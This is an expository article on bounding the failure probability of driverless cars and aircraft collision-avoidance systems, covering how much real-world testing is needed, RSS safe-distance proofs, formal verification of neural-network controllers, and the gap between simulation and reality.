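# Bounding the failure probability of autonomous systems with simulation and physics, and the gap between simulation and reality

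## Why real-world testing alone cannot show that failures are rare

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions without a person directing it from moment to moment. Driverless cars are the best-known example, and others include delivery drones, warehouse robots and software agents that handle bookings or refunds. Before such a system goes into use, its makers and the authorities who license it want to know how often it will fail. Engineers usually find this out by running many copies of a product until some break. This works badly for a car that might kill someone once in a hundred million miles, because almost any affordable amount of test driving will involve no deaths, whether or not the car is safe enough.

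Engineers therefore use two substitutes for road testing. They can prove from the equations of motion that a collision is impossible under certain assumptions about, for example, braking force or reaction time. They can also run the car's software in simulation for far more miles than a test fleet could cover. Both methods use a model of the world, so their results apply to real roads only to the extent that the model accurately represents them.

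### What the number refers to

The claim that a driverless car fails less than once in a million hours has no clear meaning unless we specify which events count as failures and where the car will drive. The choice of event greatly affects the failure rate. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses 2013 figures for human drivers in the United States as its benchmark: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Reported crashes were thus about 170 times as frequent as deaths, and including an estimate of unreported crashes raises the crash figure to 382.

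The unit of exposure can be an hour, a mile, or one encounter such as a left turn across traffic. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour. They also point out that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that nobody knew how to use a figure from one environment to calculate the figure for another. For a car, the environment might be city streets in dry daylight at 10 to 15 metres per second. Miles on an empty road add to the total but provide very little evidence about reliability in those conditions.

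Even once failure is defined, it can be hard to tell whether a failure occurred. Test cars usually carry a safety driver who takes over when something looks wrong, and analysts then have to work out what the car would have done otherwise. Automatic interventions raise the same difficulty. Salako and Muhammad (2026) observe in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not show that it needed to brake.

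O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, put the target into a form that covers all these choices. The car follows a policy, the rule (often a learned one) by which it chooses actions from what it senses. It meets a scenario X: a place, a set of starting conditions, and a way for everything else on the road to behave. Scenarios turn up with certain frequencies in ordinary traffic, and the assumed frequencies form the base distribution P₀. A function f measures how safely a scenario went, with low values meaning danger. O'Kelly and colleagues mostly use the shortest time to collision that occurs during the run. With a danger threshold γ, the failure probability is

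p = P₀(f(X) ≤ γ),

the chance that a scenario drawn from ordinary traffic ends at or below the threshold.

Verifying that a policy is correct requires a definition of "correct", and O'Kelly and colleagues doubt that anyone can write one down, which is a reason to estimate the probability of failure instead. Their example is a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. Whether that was right depends on who was near the junction, and a full specification would need an endless list of such exceptions.

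A simulator is a program that computes how a scenario unfolds under a given policy, and so returns f(X). The sim-to-real gap is any difference between how the system performs in the simulator and how it performs in the world. Under the definition of p, a gap can arise because P₀ gives the wrong frequencies, or because the simulator computes the wrong outcome for a scenario when its tyres, cameras or pedestrians are unlike real ones. Driving on real roads avoids the second problem entirely, and the first as well if the test routes resemble later use, but it doesn't provide enough data to show that failures are rare.

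### The rule of three

Suppose a car goes through n independent trials, each with the same failure probability p. The chance that it gets through all of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now find the value of p at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure probability were higher than 3/n, a record with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper confidence bound and call this approximation the rule of three. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and at 50%, a level carmakers sometimes use for components, it becomes 0.7.

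Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, take 10⁻⁶ per hour as the rate of fatal accidents under human drivers. They expect society to demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines, 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the human rate takes 3 million failure-free hours, or 90 million miles at 30 miles per hour. Showing that it meets the lower rate takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or 90 billion miles.

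Their own totals are smaller, 30 million and 30 billion miles, because they use 1/p hours where the rule of three uses 3/p. They present these totals as a minimum, and their lemma explains why such a short test would provide little evidence. If p is below 0.1, then 1/p independent trials will contain no failure with probability at least e⁻², about 13.5%. The exact probability, (1 − p) raised to the power 1/p, is higher, close to e⁻¹, or 37%, when p is small. So a car that kills someone once in a million hours on average has better than a one-in-three chance of driving a million hours without killing anyone, and a test of that length could not reliably distinguish it from a car that never kills anyone.

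Kalra and Paddock calculate per mile, and find that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. This is about three times the 90 million miles above because the human death rate they use, converted at 30 miles per hour, is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a third of the round number that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use. They then drop the assumption that the fleet has no failures. To estimate its death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred. The distance in the last row of their results, below, also gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

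| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, after a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5, 400 and 500 years to cover the three distances in the deaths column, but only about a month to cover the first distance in the crash column. Road testing can therefore provide useful evidence about common failures. Near misses and safety-driver takeovers may be poor evidence about rare ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the link between near misses and accidents to break down in just the difficult, rare cases, and a developer can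 reduce the number of takeovers by choosing easy roads.

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, calls the 400-year figure silly because it assumes only a hundred cars. A hundred thousand cars, each driven for one hour on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, and because the number of years depends on fleet size, the total mileage is the more robust result. But Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could show before release. A fleet of a hundred thousand cars would already be on sale, so it could produce the evidence only by exposing the public to the risk in question. The cars also could not be changed in any way that altered their failure rate during those 14 years. Records from operating fleets are still useful for other purposes, such as checking what earlier simulations predicted.

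### The same limit in aviation

Researchers studying software in aircraft and other critical systems had described the same limit by 1993. Civil aviation requires critical equipment to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

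"Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" considers an observer with no prior opinion who has watched software run for t₀ hours without a failure. Under the paper's assumptions, the probability that the software survives a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the odds of surviving another 1,000 are therefore even, and an observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours has to watch for a billion hours first.

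Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach a similar conclusion using classical statistics. A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. A single copy on a test bench would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure, and 10,000 copies tested in parallel would still take 114 years. Butler and Finelli also tried fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the trend in the failure rate. In one program whose failure rate fell steadily with each fix, testers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

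Computers have become much faster since then. When Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they accepted that engineers could now run very long tests on emulated systems. It can still be doubtful whether the test set-up reproduces real use, and whether the program that marks each output as right or wrong can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what can be claimed. How much anyone can claim, and with what confidence, depends on the system and the available evidence.

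### What a software update does to the record

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that p stays constant, but neither is quite true of a car. Successive decisions on one drive depend on each other, so Salako and Muhammad call independence an approximation at best. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses a model that allows for dependence between miles. In that model, several failures in a row require more additional testing than the same number spread out.

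The second assumption is more of a problem because developers change the software all the time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the strictest view, that changing even one line of planning code means driving the 30 billion miles again, because nobody can know that the change introduced no new failure. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this concern applies even to a small fix. A repair can create a new fault, with no limit on how serious it might be, and the only way they see to gain confidence in the repair is to run the new version for a long time.

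Some of the evidence gathered before a software update can still apply afterward if the system's design allows it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider a car in which a simple, separate safety unit can stop the vehicle whatever the learned software does. If that unit largely determines the overall failure rate, updates to the rest of the system may leave the rate roughly constant. They call this a first approximation, since each update also changes the mistakes that the unit has to catch. For larger changes, they model the failure rates before and after as two related unknowns, so the weight given to old miles depends on what the assessor can justify about how the rates are related. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that each software version still needs some road testing of its own.

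With simulation, a developer can rerun a billion virtual miles overnight after every change, but a change to the driving policy can also make earlier validation of the simulator unreliable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that matches reality to within 10⁻⁹ for one policy. The developer then installs a new policy which, with probability 10⁻⁸, makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulated drivers never react that way, the simulator misses a risk ten times larger than its supposed error, although it was accurate for the old policy. The example shows that validation for one policy may not hold for another, but experiments are needed to find out how often it fails to hold.

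### How far prior knowledge helps

Developers know something about a car before they test it on the road. Bayesian statistics represents this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it as the car drives more miles. But driving without failures provides so little information about very low failure rates that the choice of prior can determine the estimate.

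Zhao and colleagues use a cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below some ambitious goal ε, and a floor below which no real car could go. The method then searches all the priors that fit these statements and keeps the one least favourable to the car. With a clean record of n miles and a claimed bound b, the least favourable prior places probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. Posterior confidence in the bound is then

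θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Let b be the human death rate and ε a hundredth of it. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets ε reaches 95% confidence that it meets b after about 69 million miles without a fatality. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), the conference version of the work, compares this figure with the classical 275 million. The saving comes from the assessor's initial confidence, which makes up most of the final confidence. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 273 million miles, which saves almost nothing, and one who starts at 95% needs no miles at all. Strigini, in the message to which Jones was replying, likewise says that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence one could justify beforehand.

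Zhao and colleagues name simulation and the verification of safety subsystems as sources of that earlier confidence, so θ depends partly on how reliable the simulator is. The method can also require much more driving when failures occur during testing. In an example with 43 deaths, it takes 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods. Poor records add to the problem. Salako and Muhammad find that even an assessor who tries to use a log cautiously can end up overconfident when it shows that a safety monitor erred but not whether the monitor raised a false alarm or missed a danger.

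### Estimates, bounds and proofs

Later evidence about rare failures comes as estimates, confidence bounds and proofs, which are easy to mistake for one another. An estimate is a best guess at the failure probability p, such as the number of failures divided by the number of trials. If there have been no failures, that estimate is zero, which hardly anyone would believe. According to O'Kelly and colleagues, an estimate with a relative error of δ takes roughly 1/(pδ²) trials, so a typical error of 10% takes about 100/p. Importance sampling can reduce that number by drawing dangerous scenarios more often and then correcting for the higher frequency.

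A confidence bound is an upper limit on the failure rate. A thousand trials without a failure give a 95% bound of 0.003, but the true rate may be a millionth of that, and more trials without a failure will keep lowering the bound even if the car never changes. The 95% describes the method, which gives a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of repeated tests. It is therefore not the probability that this particular car is safe enough. Only the Bayesian calculation gives that probability, and it needs a prior.

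A proof has no sampling error and covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including untested ones. But if the proof contains a mistake, the real failure rate could be anything from very low to very high, as Littlewood and Strigini note. They are more concerned that a proof applies only to a formal description of the product and its surroundings. For example, a theorem that assumes a certain braking force does not apply to a car on ice that cannot brake that hard, and it does not include how often the car will be on ice.

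## What the equations of motion can prove

A proof about a moving vehicle starts from equations that link its position, speed and acceleration. On any road where a car's brakes slow it by at least 4 metres per second every second, the car can stop from 30 metres per second within 112.5 metres. The proof is harder when a second vehicle is also moving, and harder still when a neural network controls the car.

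### The safe following distance

The best-known proof of this kind for driverless cars comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: keep enough distance to avoid hitting the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another. The first rule requires a formula for the minimum safe following distance.

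Suppose a rear car travels at speed v behind a front car travelling at speed u in a single lane. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at a rate B. The rear car takes a response time ρ to start braking, and in the worst case it spends that time accelerating at a rate a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, which is lower than B. The gap it needs comes from four distances:

- At constant speed, the rear car would travel vρ during the response time.
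- Accelerating adds ½aρ² to this distance and raises the car's speed to v + aρ.
- Braking from that speed to a standstill takes a further (v + aρ)²/(2b).
- The front car travels u²/(2B) while it brakes, which gives the rear car that much more room.

The minimum safe gap is therefore

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if this comes out negative.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop, but this is enough to rule out a collision while they are moving because b is lower than B. Until the front car stops, it loses speed faster than the rear car, so once the gap begins to shrink, it keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The cars are therefore closest either at the start or when both have stopped. If the rear car braked harder than the front one, they could be closest while still moving, and the formula would no longer be enough.

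Take two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s², rear braking of 4 m/s² and front braking of 8 m/s². Then

d = 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.25 = 79.1 metres.

If a wet road cuts the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², its braking distance rises from 120.1 to 160.2 metres, and the gap it needs rises from 79.1 to 119.2 metres. A car that had kept only the 79.1-metre gap would have 120.1 metres in which to brake before reaching the stopped front car. It would hit that car at √(31² − 2 × 3 × 120.1), or about 15.5 m/s, which is half its original speed. The formula is correct, but the guarantee of stopping in time fails when braking is a quarter weaker than assumed.

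Rain would probably weaken the front car's brakes as well. If they also lost a quarter of their force, the necessary gap would be 100.4 metres, and a rear car that had kept 79.1 metres would crash at about 11 m/s. But the front car may have better tyres and lose less braking force, so 100.4 metres may not be enough.

The rear car cannot determine B, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe choosing its value as a trade-off. A very high value makes the assumption almost always true. In the extreme case, however, the rear car would treat every car ahead as stationary and keep a gap of 135.4 metres in the example, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, with different values for wet roads, ice and snow. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, cites a published set of parameters with the same accelerations as above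 but a response time of 0.3 s, which gives a gap of 69.9 metres.

Hasuo also points out that the theorem leaves out physically possible events, such as a comet hitting the front car and stopping it dead. A more ordinary example is the front car running into a stationary lorry, which would also stop it much faster than its brakes could.

### From one emergency stop to a whole journey

The formula covers only a single emergency, so RSS adds a procedure called the proper response to cover a whole drive. When the gap falls below d, the rear car must not accelerate harder than a during the response time. It must then brake at a rate of at least b until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Once stopped, it must stay stopped while the gap is unsafe.

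The proof is by induction. The car starts at a safe distance. If the gap later becomes unsafe, it was still safe just before, and the formula guarantees that the proper response begun at that moment will avoid a collision. The response ends with the car either at a safe distance or stationary, and the same argument applies to whatever happens next, so the guarantee has no time limit.

In traffic, the car calculates the highest acceleration it may use with respect to each other vehicle and keeps to the lowest of these limits. This works because the rules never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that they would conflict if, for example, a car had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, because the car in front of it might be braking at the same time. RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance, and a situation is defined as dangerous only when two cars are too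 close both lengthwise and sideways. On a road with several parallel lanes, no cars collide if every car follows the proper response.

Junctions, merging lanes and pedestrians need further definitions. Hasuo observes that each type of scenario requires its own rule and proof, and that the number of scenarios is enormous.

### Checking the proof by machine

The original RSS proofs were done on paper, and Hasuo worried that people would make mistakes in them as the scenarios became more complex. He suggested using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about hybrid systems, in which a computer makes decisions at separate moments while something physical moves continuously. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used KeYmaera X for the case of two cars in one lane.

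The model is a loop. In each pass, the controller compares the gap with the safe distance. If the gap is large enough, both cars may use any acceleration within their limits. Otherwise, they must follow the proper response. The cars then move according to differential equations in which speed is the rate of change of position and acceleration is the rate of change of speed. The loop can repeat any number of times. Because the model doesn't specify which permitted acceleration a car uses, a proof about the model covers every controller that stays within the limits. Researchers call such a set of permitted choices a control envelope.

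The proof depends on finding an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and remains true after every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that the rear car would stop behind the front car if both braked now, the front car as hard as possible and the rear car at its guaranteed rate. Strauss and Mitsch used it to prove that cars travelling in the same direction never collide, and they used a similar invariant for cars travelling towards each other. They also proved that the safe distance is the smallest possible, since some sequence of permitted actions ends in a collision if the cars start any closer.

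They left sideways movement for later work. They could treat forward and backward travel separately because a car has to stop before it can reverse, but a car can drift left and then right without stopping. The model also leaves out tyre friction. Including it would make the equations of motion much harder to solve.

To extend a proof about an envelope to a particular piece of code, Strauss and Mitsch wrote a specific rule for choosing accelerations, proved that its choices always lie within the envelope, and gave a method for translating such rules into Python. They proved that, if the computer does exact arithmetic, the Python program can reach only states that the original model can also reach. Any collision that occurs when the program runs must therefore also be possible in the model.

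For code without such a proof, they use KeYmaera X to derive a monitor, a formula that compares the state of the cars before and after each step and raises an alarm if the model does not permit the change. In one test, they gave the rear car a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when the proper response would still have prevented the crash. If a test ended in a collision with no earlier alarm, the model would be wrong. A monitor can also check the equations of motion this way. It could detect that a car on a wet road was slowing at 3 m/s² when the proof assumed 4 m/s², but only after the car had started to brake, when the gap might already be too small.

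### Reachability analysis

Finding an invariant takes ingenuity. Reachability analysis instead calculates every state the system could reach. Suppose a car is somewhere in the first metre of a lane, moving at a steady speed between 29 and 31 m/s. One second later it must be between 29 and 32 metres along. Repeating the calculation for every permitted acceleration gives the region where the car might be at each later moment. If this region never overlaps the region for another vehicle, the two cannot collide from any of the possible starting states.

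The exact regions quickly become complicated, so programs usually replace them with larger, simpler shapes. If the enlarged regions stay apart, the vehicles are certain to miss each other. If the regions overlap, the danger may be real, or the overlap may come only from the enlargement. Most such analyses stop at a fixed time, whereas the RSS induction covers a journey of any length.

The calculation can also run backward from every possible collision, working out which states could have come just before it, and which could have come before those. If none of these chains leads back to an ordinary starting state, a collision is impossible.

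### Neural networks inside the proof

Researchers have tested these methods most thoroughly on ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for many encounters and stored it in tables. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the tables took up over 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers, and a proposed replacement used 45 small neural networks that took up about 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network to use.

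A proof that the networks prevent collisions has to include how the aircraft move in response to the advice. At first, most researchers examined the networks on their own, proving, for instance, that a network always advises a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, object that this doesn't show that the aircraft will miss each other, since the turn could come too late or the next piece of advice could undo it.

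Bak and Tran made this manageable by rounding the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to the network. The network then has a finite number of inputs, so a computer can run it on each one without analysing its internal workings. They started from every near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude. For each one, they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and kept the positions in which the network would have given the advice that led to the near collision. They repeated this until no earlier positions remained or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin.

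Bak and Tran made assumptions that favoured the system: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed the advice instantly, and the other aircraft flew straight at constant speed. The search still found collisions within about a minute, and these also happened when they replayed them on the original networks without rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of the other's path when the network turned it back. When they considered only aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved there were no collisions by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. This proof covers only the system with rounding, so the original networks could still fail.

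Bak and Tran also looked for collisions with random simulations. When the two aircraft stayed at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other, 150 million encounters contained only about seven, and the protected aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second in any of them. The backward search had found a collision with that aircraft flying at 964 feet per second. The backward search was far better at showing that a failure exists, but it doesn't measure how often the failure would happen. The simulated frequencies don't give collision rates for real flights either, because Bak and Tran drew the starting conditions evenly from the whole operating range.

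Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, extend the kind of proof that KeYmaera X checks to neural networks. They start with a control envelope already proved safe and check whether the network outputs an action inside it in every state that satisfies the invariant. If it does, the safety proof also covers the network, with no time limit. A network controlling a car that follows another could be trained to drive smoothly or save fuel, provided that its accelerations always stayed within the permitted range.

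Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, and considered encounters with an aircraft in level flight. Of eight cases, which differed in the previous advice, the networks were safe in two and unsafe in six. In one unsafe encounter, a network that had advised a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute switched to advising a descent at the same rate, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later. When the other aircraft could also climb or descend, failures appeared in the two cases that had been safe. The researchers also trained a network to steer an airship through changing winds. It performed very well on average, but the method showed that it was unsafe over large parts of its input range, where unlikely gusts could make it fail.

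Another approach is to correct the network's mistakes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compared networks with simplified versions of the collision-avoidance tables at every point on a grid. The best designs gave the same advice as the table for at least 97% of the points, and a small extra table, which the system checks first, stores the table's advice for the rest. The combined system matches the full table at every grid point and uses far less memory. But the comparison doesn't show that the table itself prevents collisions, and the combined system would reproduce any unsafe advice in it. According to Teuber and colleagues, earlier researchers had found that an original proposal for the ACAS X family was unsafe.

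### Why camera images are harder

All these networks take only a few numbers as input. Five inputs with 100 possible values each give 10 billion combinations, which a computer can at least search in part. An image of only 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, a number with 237 digits. Bak and Tran accept that their method works only for systems with few inputs.

Analysing the inside of the network avoids listing every input, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues had verified contained 270 neurons. They note that other tools can handle hundreds of thousands, but only by checking tiny regions around particular inputs. *Closing the Loop* (2026) still describes it as an open question whether the methods that work for large networks in isolation can also verify a network together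 with the machine it controls.

Nobody has an equation for what a camera records, a further problem that faster computers would not solve. The equations of motion give the next distance between two cars from their present distance and speeds. To include a camera, a proof would also need a function that turns the cars' positions into pixels, accounting for sunlight, rain, dirt on the lens and the appearance of every vehicle on the road. One benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses a second neural network as the image model, generating variations of a picture of a handwritten digit. The task is to prove that a classifier recognises all of them. Such a proof covers only images that the second network can produce, and only experiments can settle whether real cameras produce others.

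Proofs about driving therefore usually assume that the car already knows the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing errors separately, using redundant sensors. Hasuo recommends adding a separate safety unit, like the one in the car that Zhao and colleagues consider, so that nobody has to verify the planning software. The unit checks the RSS conditions and, when one is about to fail, hands control to a basic controller that carries out the proper response. The main controller can then be a neural network of any size, but the unit still needs correct distances and speeds.

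### Absence of blame and absence of collisions

A common objection to RSS is that it proves only that a car is not to blame for collisions, not that it will avoid them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues agree that no car can guarantee to avoid every collision. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if the cars around it all close in, and it could avoid such situations only by staying parked. They therefore set out to prove that a car will never cause an accident. They base this on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others but not to prepare for everything someone else might do.

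Other proofs about traffic have the same limitation. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) notes that Althoff and colleagues use reachability analysis to predict where other road users might go, but leave out behaviour that would make the other person solely responsible for a crash. If they included everything physically possible, the reachable regions would soon fill the road. Hasuo thinks it is unrealistic to expect RSS to end traffic accidents, but he sees a benefit in settling who is liable. Uncertainty about liability, he argues, discourages manufacturers from selling driverless cars.

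The objection is more serious when people often do what the rules assume they won't. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes a simulated encounter in which a pedestrian walked into the front corner of a car, although the behaviour was proper under RSS at every moment.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' fifth rule covers cases where another road user fails to respond properly. The car must then look for an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or moving aside, and carry it out if it would prevent the collision without violating the car's obligations to anyone else. The stress test used only the rules about forward and sideways distance, so it doesn't show whether the fifth rule would have saved the pedestrian.

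The fifth rule makes RSS more demanding than the objection suggests, but the theorem still doesn't guarantee that there will be no collisions. To plan an evasive manoeuvre, the car predicts that the other road user will keep the same acceleration, or stay still after stopping, and a frightened pedestrian may do something else. There may also be no suitable manoeuvre. *Vision Zero* (2019), from Mobileye, proposes extending RSS to cars with human drivers, with a system that brakes gently before a situation becomes dangerous. This could make the assumptions about other drivers true more often, but the formal guarantee would still apply only when everyone complies. The failure probability p includes collisions regardless of who is at fault, so it depends on how often people break the rules, which can't be derived from the equations of motion.

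## From a conditional proof to a failure probability

A proof about a car covers the hours in which its assumptions hold, but the car also drives through hours in which they don't. Let A mean that every assumption holds during a given hour, and let F mean that the car has a failure of the kind the proof rules out. Any failure happens either while all the assumptions hold or while at least one of them is false, so

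P(F) ≤ P(not A) + P(F given A).

The proof makes the last term zero, so the bound equals the probability that some assumption is false, which we can only estimate by measurement. If the assumptions fail in one hour out of 10,000, the bound is 10⁻⁴ per hour.

When a proof of safety has several assumptions, the probability of failure is at most the sum of the probabilities of violating each one, even if the violations tend to happen together. Suppose the brakes fall short of their assumed force in one hour in a million, the sensors miss something critical in one hour in 100,000, and another driver breaks the rules in one hour in 100. The bound is then slightly above 0.01 per hour, and better brakes would hardly lower it.

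Weast applies similar reasoning to RSS in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020). He argues that only a sensing failure can lead to an accident if the vehicle has no other fault and everyone else stays within the assumed limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also list burst tyres, a breakdown of all the sensors and serious software bugs as possible causes. Mobileye sets a goal of "zero events" for its driving policy, which is a claim about P(F given A), where F covers only accidents that the car causes.

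A more recent proof, in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), has the same division. It applies to systems that pair a machine-learning layer with a more dependable safety layer, and its guarantee covers failures of the function that the safety layer checks. The proof assumes that some other components, such as lane detection, work correctly, so their failures belong in P(not A).

The bound treats every violation as a failure, which can make it much too high. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through an example from ISO 21448, a safety standard for driver assistance and automated driving. In the example, emergency brakes may come on for no reason no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions, a rate calculated by dividing a year's collisions by the distance all vehicles drove that year. Many of these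 false activations would not end in a collision, so the limit is cautious, and showing that a system meets a more cautious limit generally takes more test driving.

Multiplying P(not A) by the probability of a failure when an assumption is false gives a tighter figure. Suppose that in one hour out of 50 the road is too wet for the 4 m/s² of braking in the earlier example. P(not A) alone gives a bound of 0.02 per hour, which is useless. But a collision also requires the car in front to brake hard, and if that happens in one hour out of 1,000, the product is 2 × 10⁻⁵. This is correct only if hard braking is no more common on wet roads. If it is five times as common, the product is 10⁻⁴. Unlike the sum, the product requires knowing how the two events are related.

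### Aircraft on parallel ocean tracks

Aviation researchers calculated a collision probability of this kind in the 1960s, for jets crossing the North Atlantic. According to *An Aircraft Collision Model*, airline owners and pilots openly disagreed about how accurately aircraft had to navigate there. Reich (1966) explained in *Analysis of Long-Range Air Traffic Systems* that controllers plan a minimum separation along the track, across it and vertically. Each has to be large enough to absorb "flying errors", the imperfections of navigation and piloting, but unnecessarily large separations cause delays and detours.

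Reich's model treats each aircraft as a box of length λx, width λy and height λz. Two boxes of the same size collide when they overlap in all three dimensions at once. Let Px, Py and Pz be the fractions of time for which a pair overlaps in each dimension, and let u, v and w be their relative speeds lengthwise, sideways and vertically. A lengthwise overlap lasts 2λx/u on average, so such overlaps begin Px × u/(2λx) times an hour. A collision happens when an overlap begins in one dimension while the boxes already overlap in the other two. Adding the three ways this can happen gives

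collisions per hour = Px Py Pz × [u/(2λx) + v/(2λy) + w/(2λz)].

Multiplying the three fractions assumes that errors in the three dimensions are independent. In a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Miller describes the model as dividing the risk into independent lateral, vertical and longitudinal parts.

The result has to stay below a target level of safety, a maximum rate of fatal accidents per flight hour. For many years, planners used a target of 2 × 10⁻⁸ for sideways separation over the North Atlantic. The International Civil Aviation Organization later set a target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ for each dimension in new systems.

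An example with invented but plausible numbers shows where the risk comes from. Two aircraft fly at the same level on tracks 60 nautical miles apart, and each has a sideways error with a standard deviation of 5 miles. Each aircraft is 0.03 miles long and wide. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the aircraft overlap sideways 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the time, or effectively never.

Now suppose that in one pair out of 10,000, a crew has entered a latitude that is wrong by one degree. One degree of latitude is 60 nautical miles, which puts that aircraft on its neighbour's track. Py rises to 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, almost all of it from the typing mistake. Suppose also that aircraft on each track are 80 miles apart, which makes Px 0.00075, and that Pz is 0.4. With relative speeds of 12, 6 and 1 knots and a height of 0.01 miles, the bracket is 350 per hour. The risk is then about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour,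 nearly twice the older target. To meet that target, crews would have to make the mistake in fewer than one pair in 18,000.

More accurate instruments would not reduce this risk. If they cut ordinary sideways errors to a tenth, the aircraft on the wrong track would follow it more exactly, and the calculated risk could rise up to tenfold. A normal curve fitted to everyday errors can't show how often such blunders happen, so authorities count them separately. For many years, they classed any deviation of 25 miles or more over the North Atlantic as a gross navigation error.

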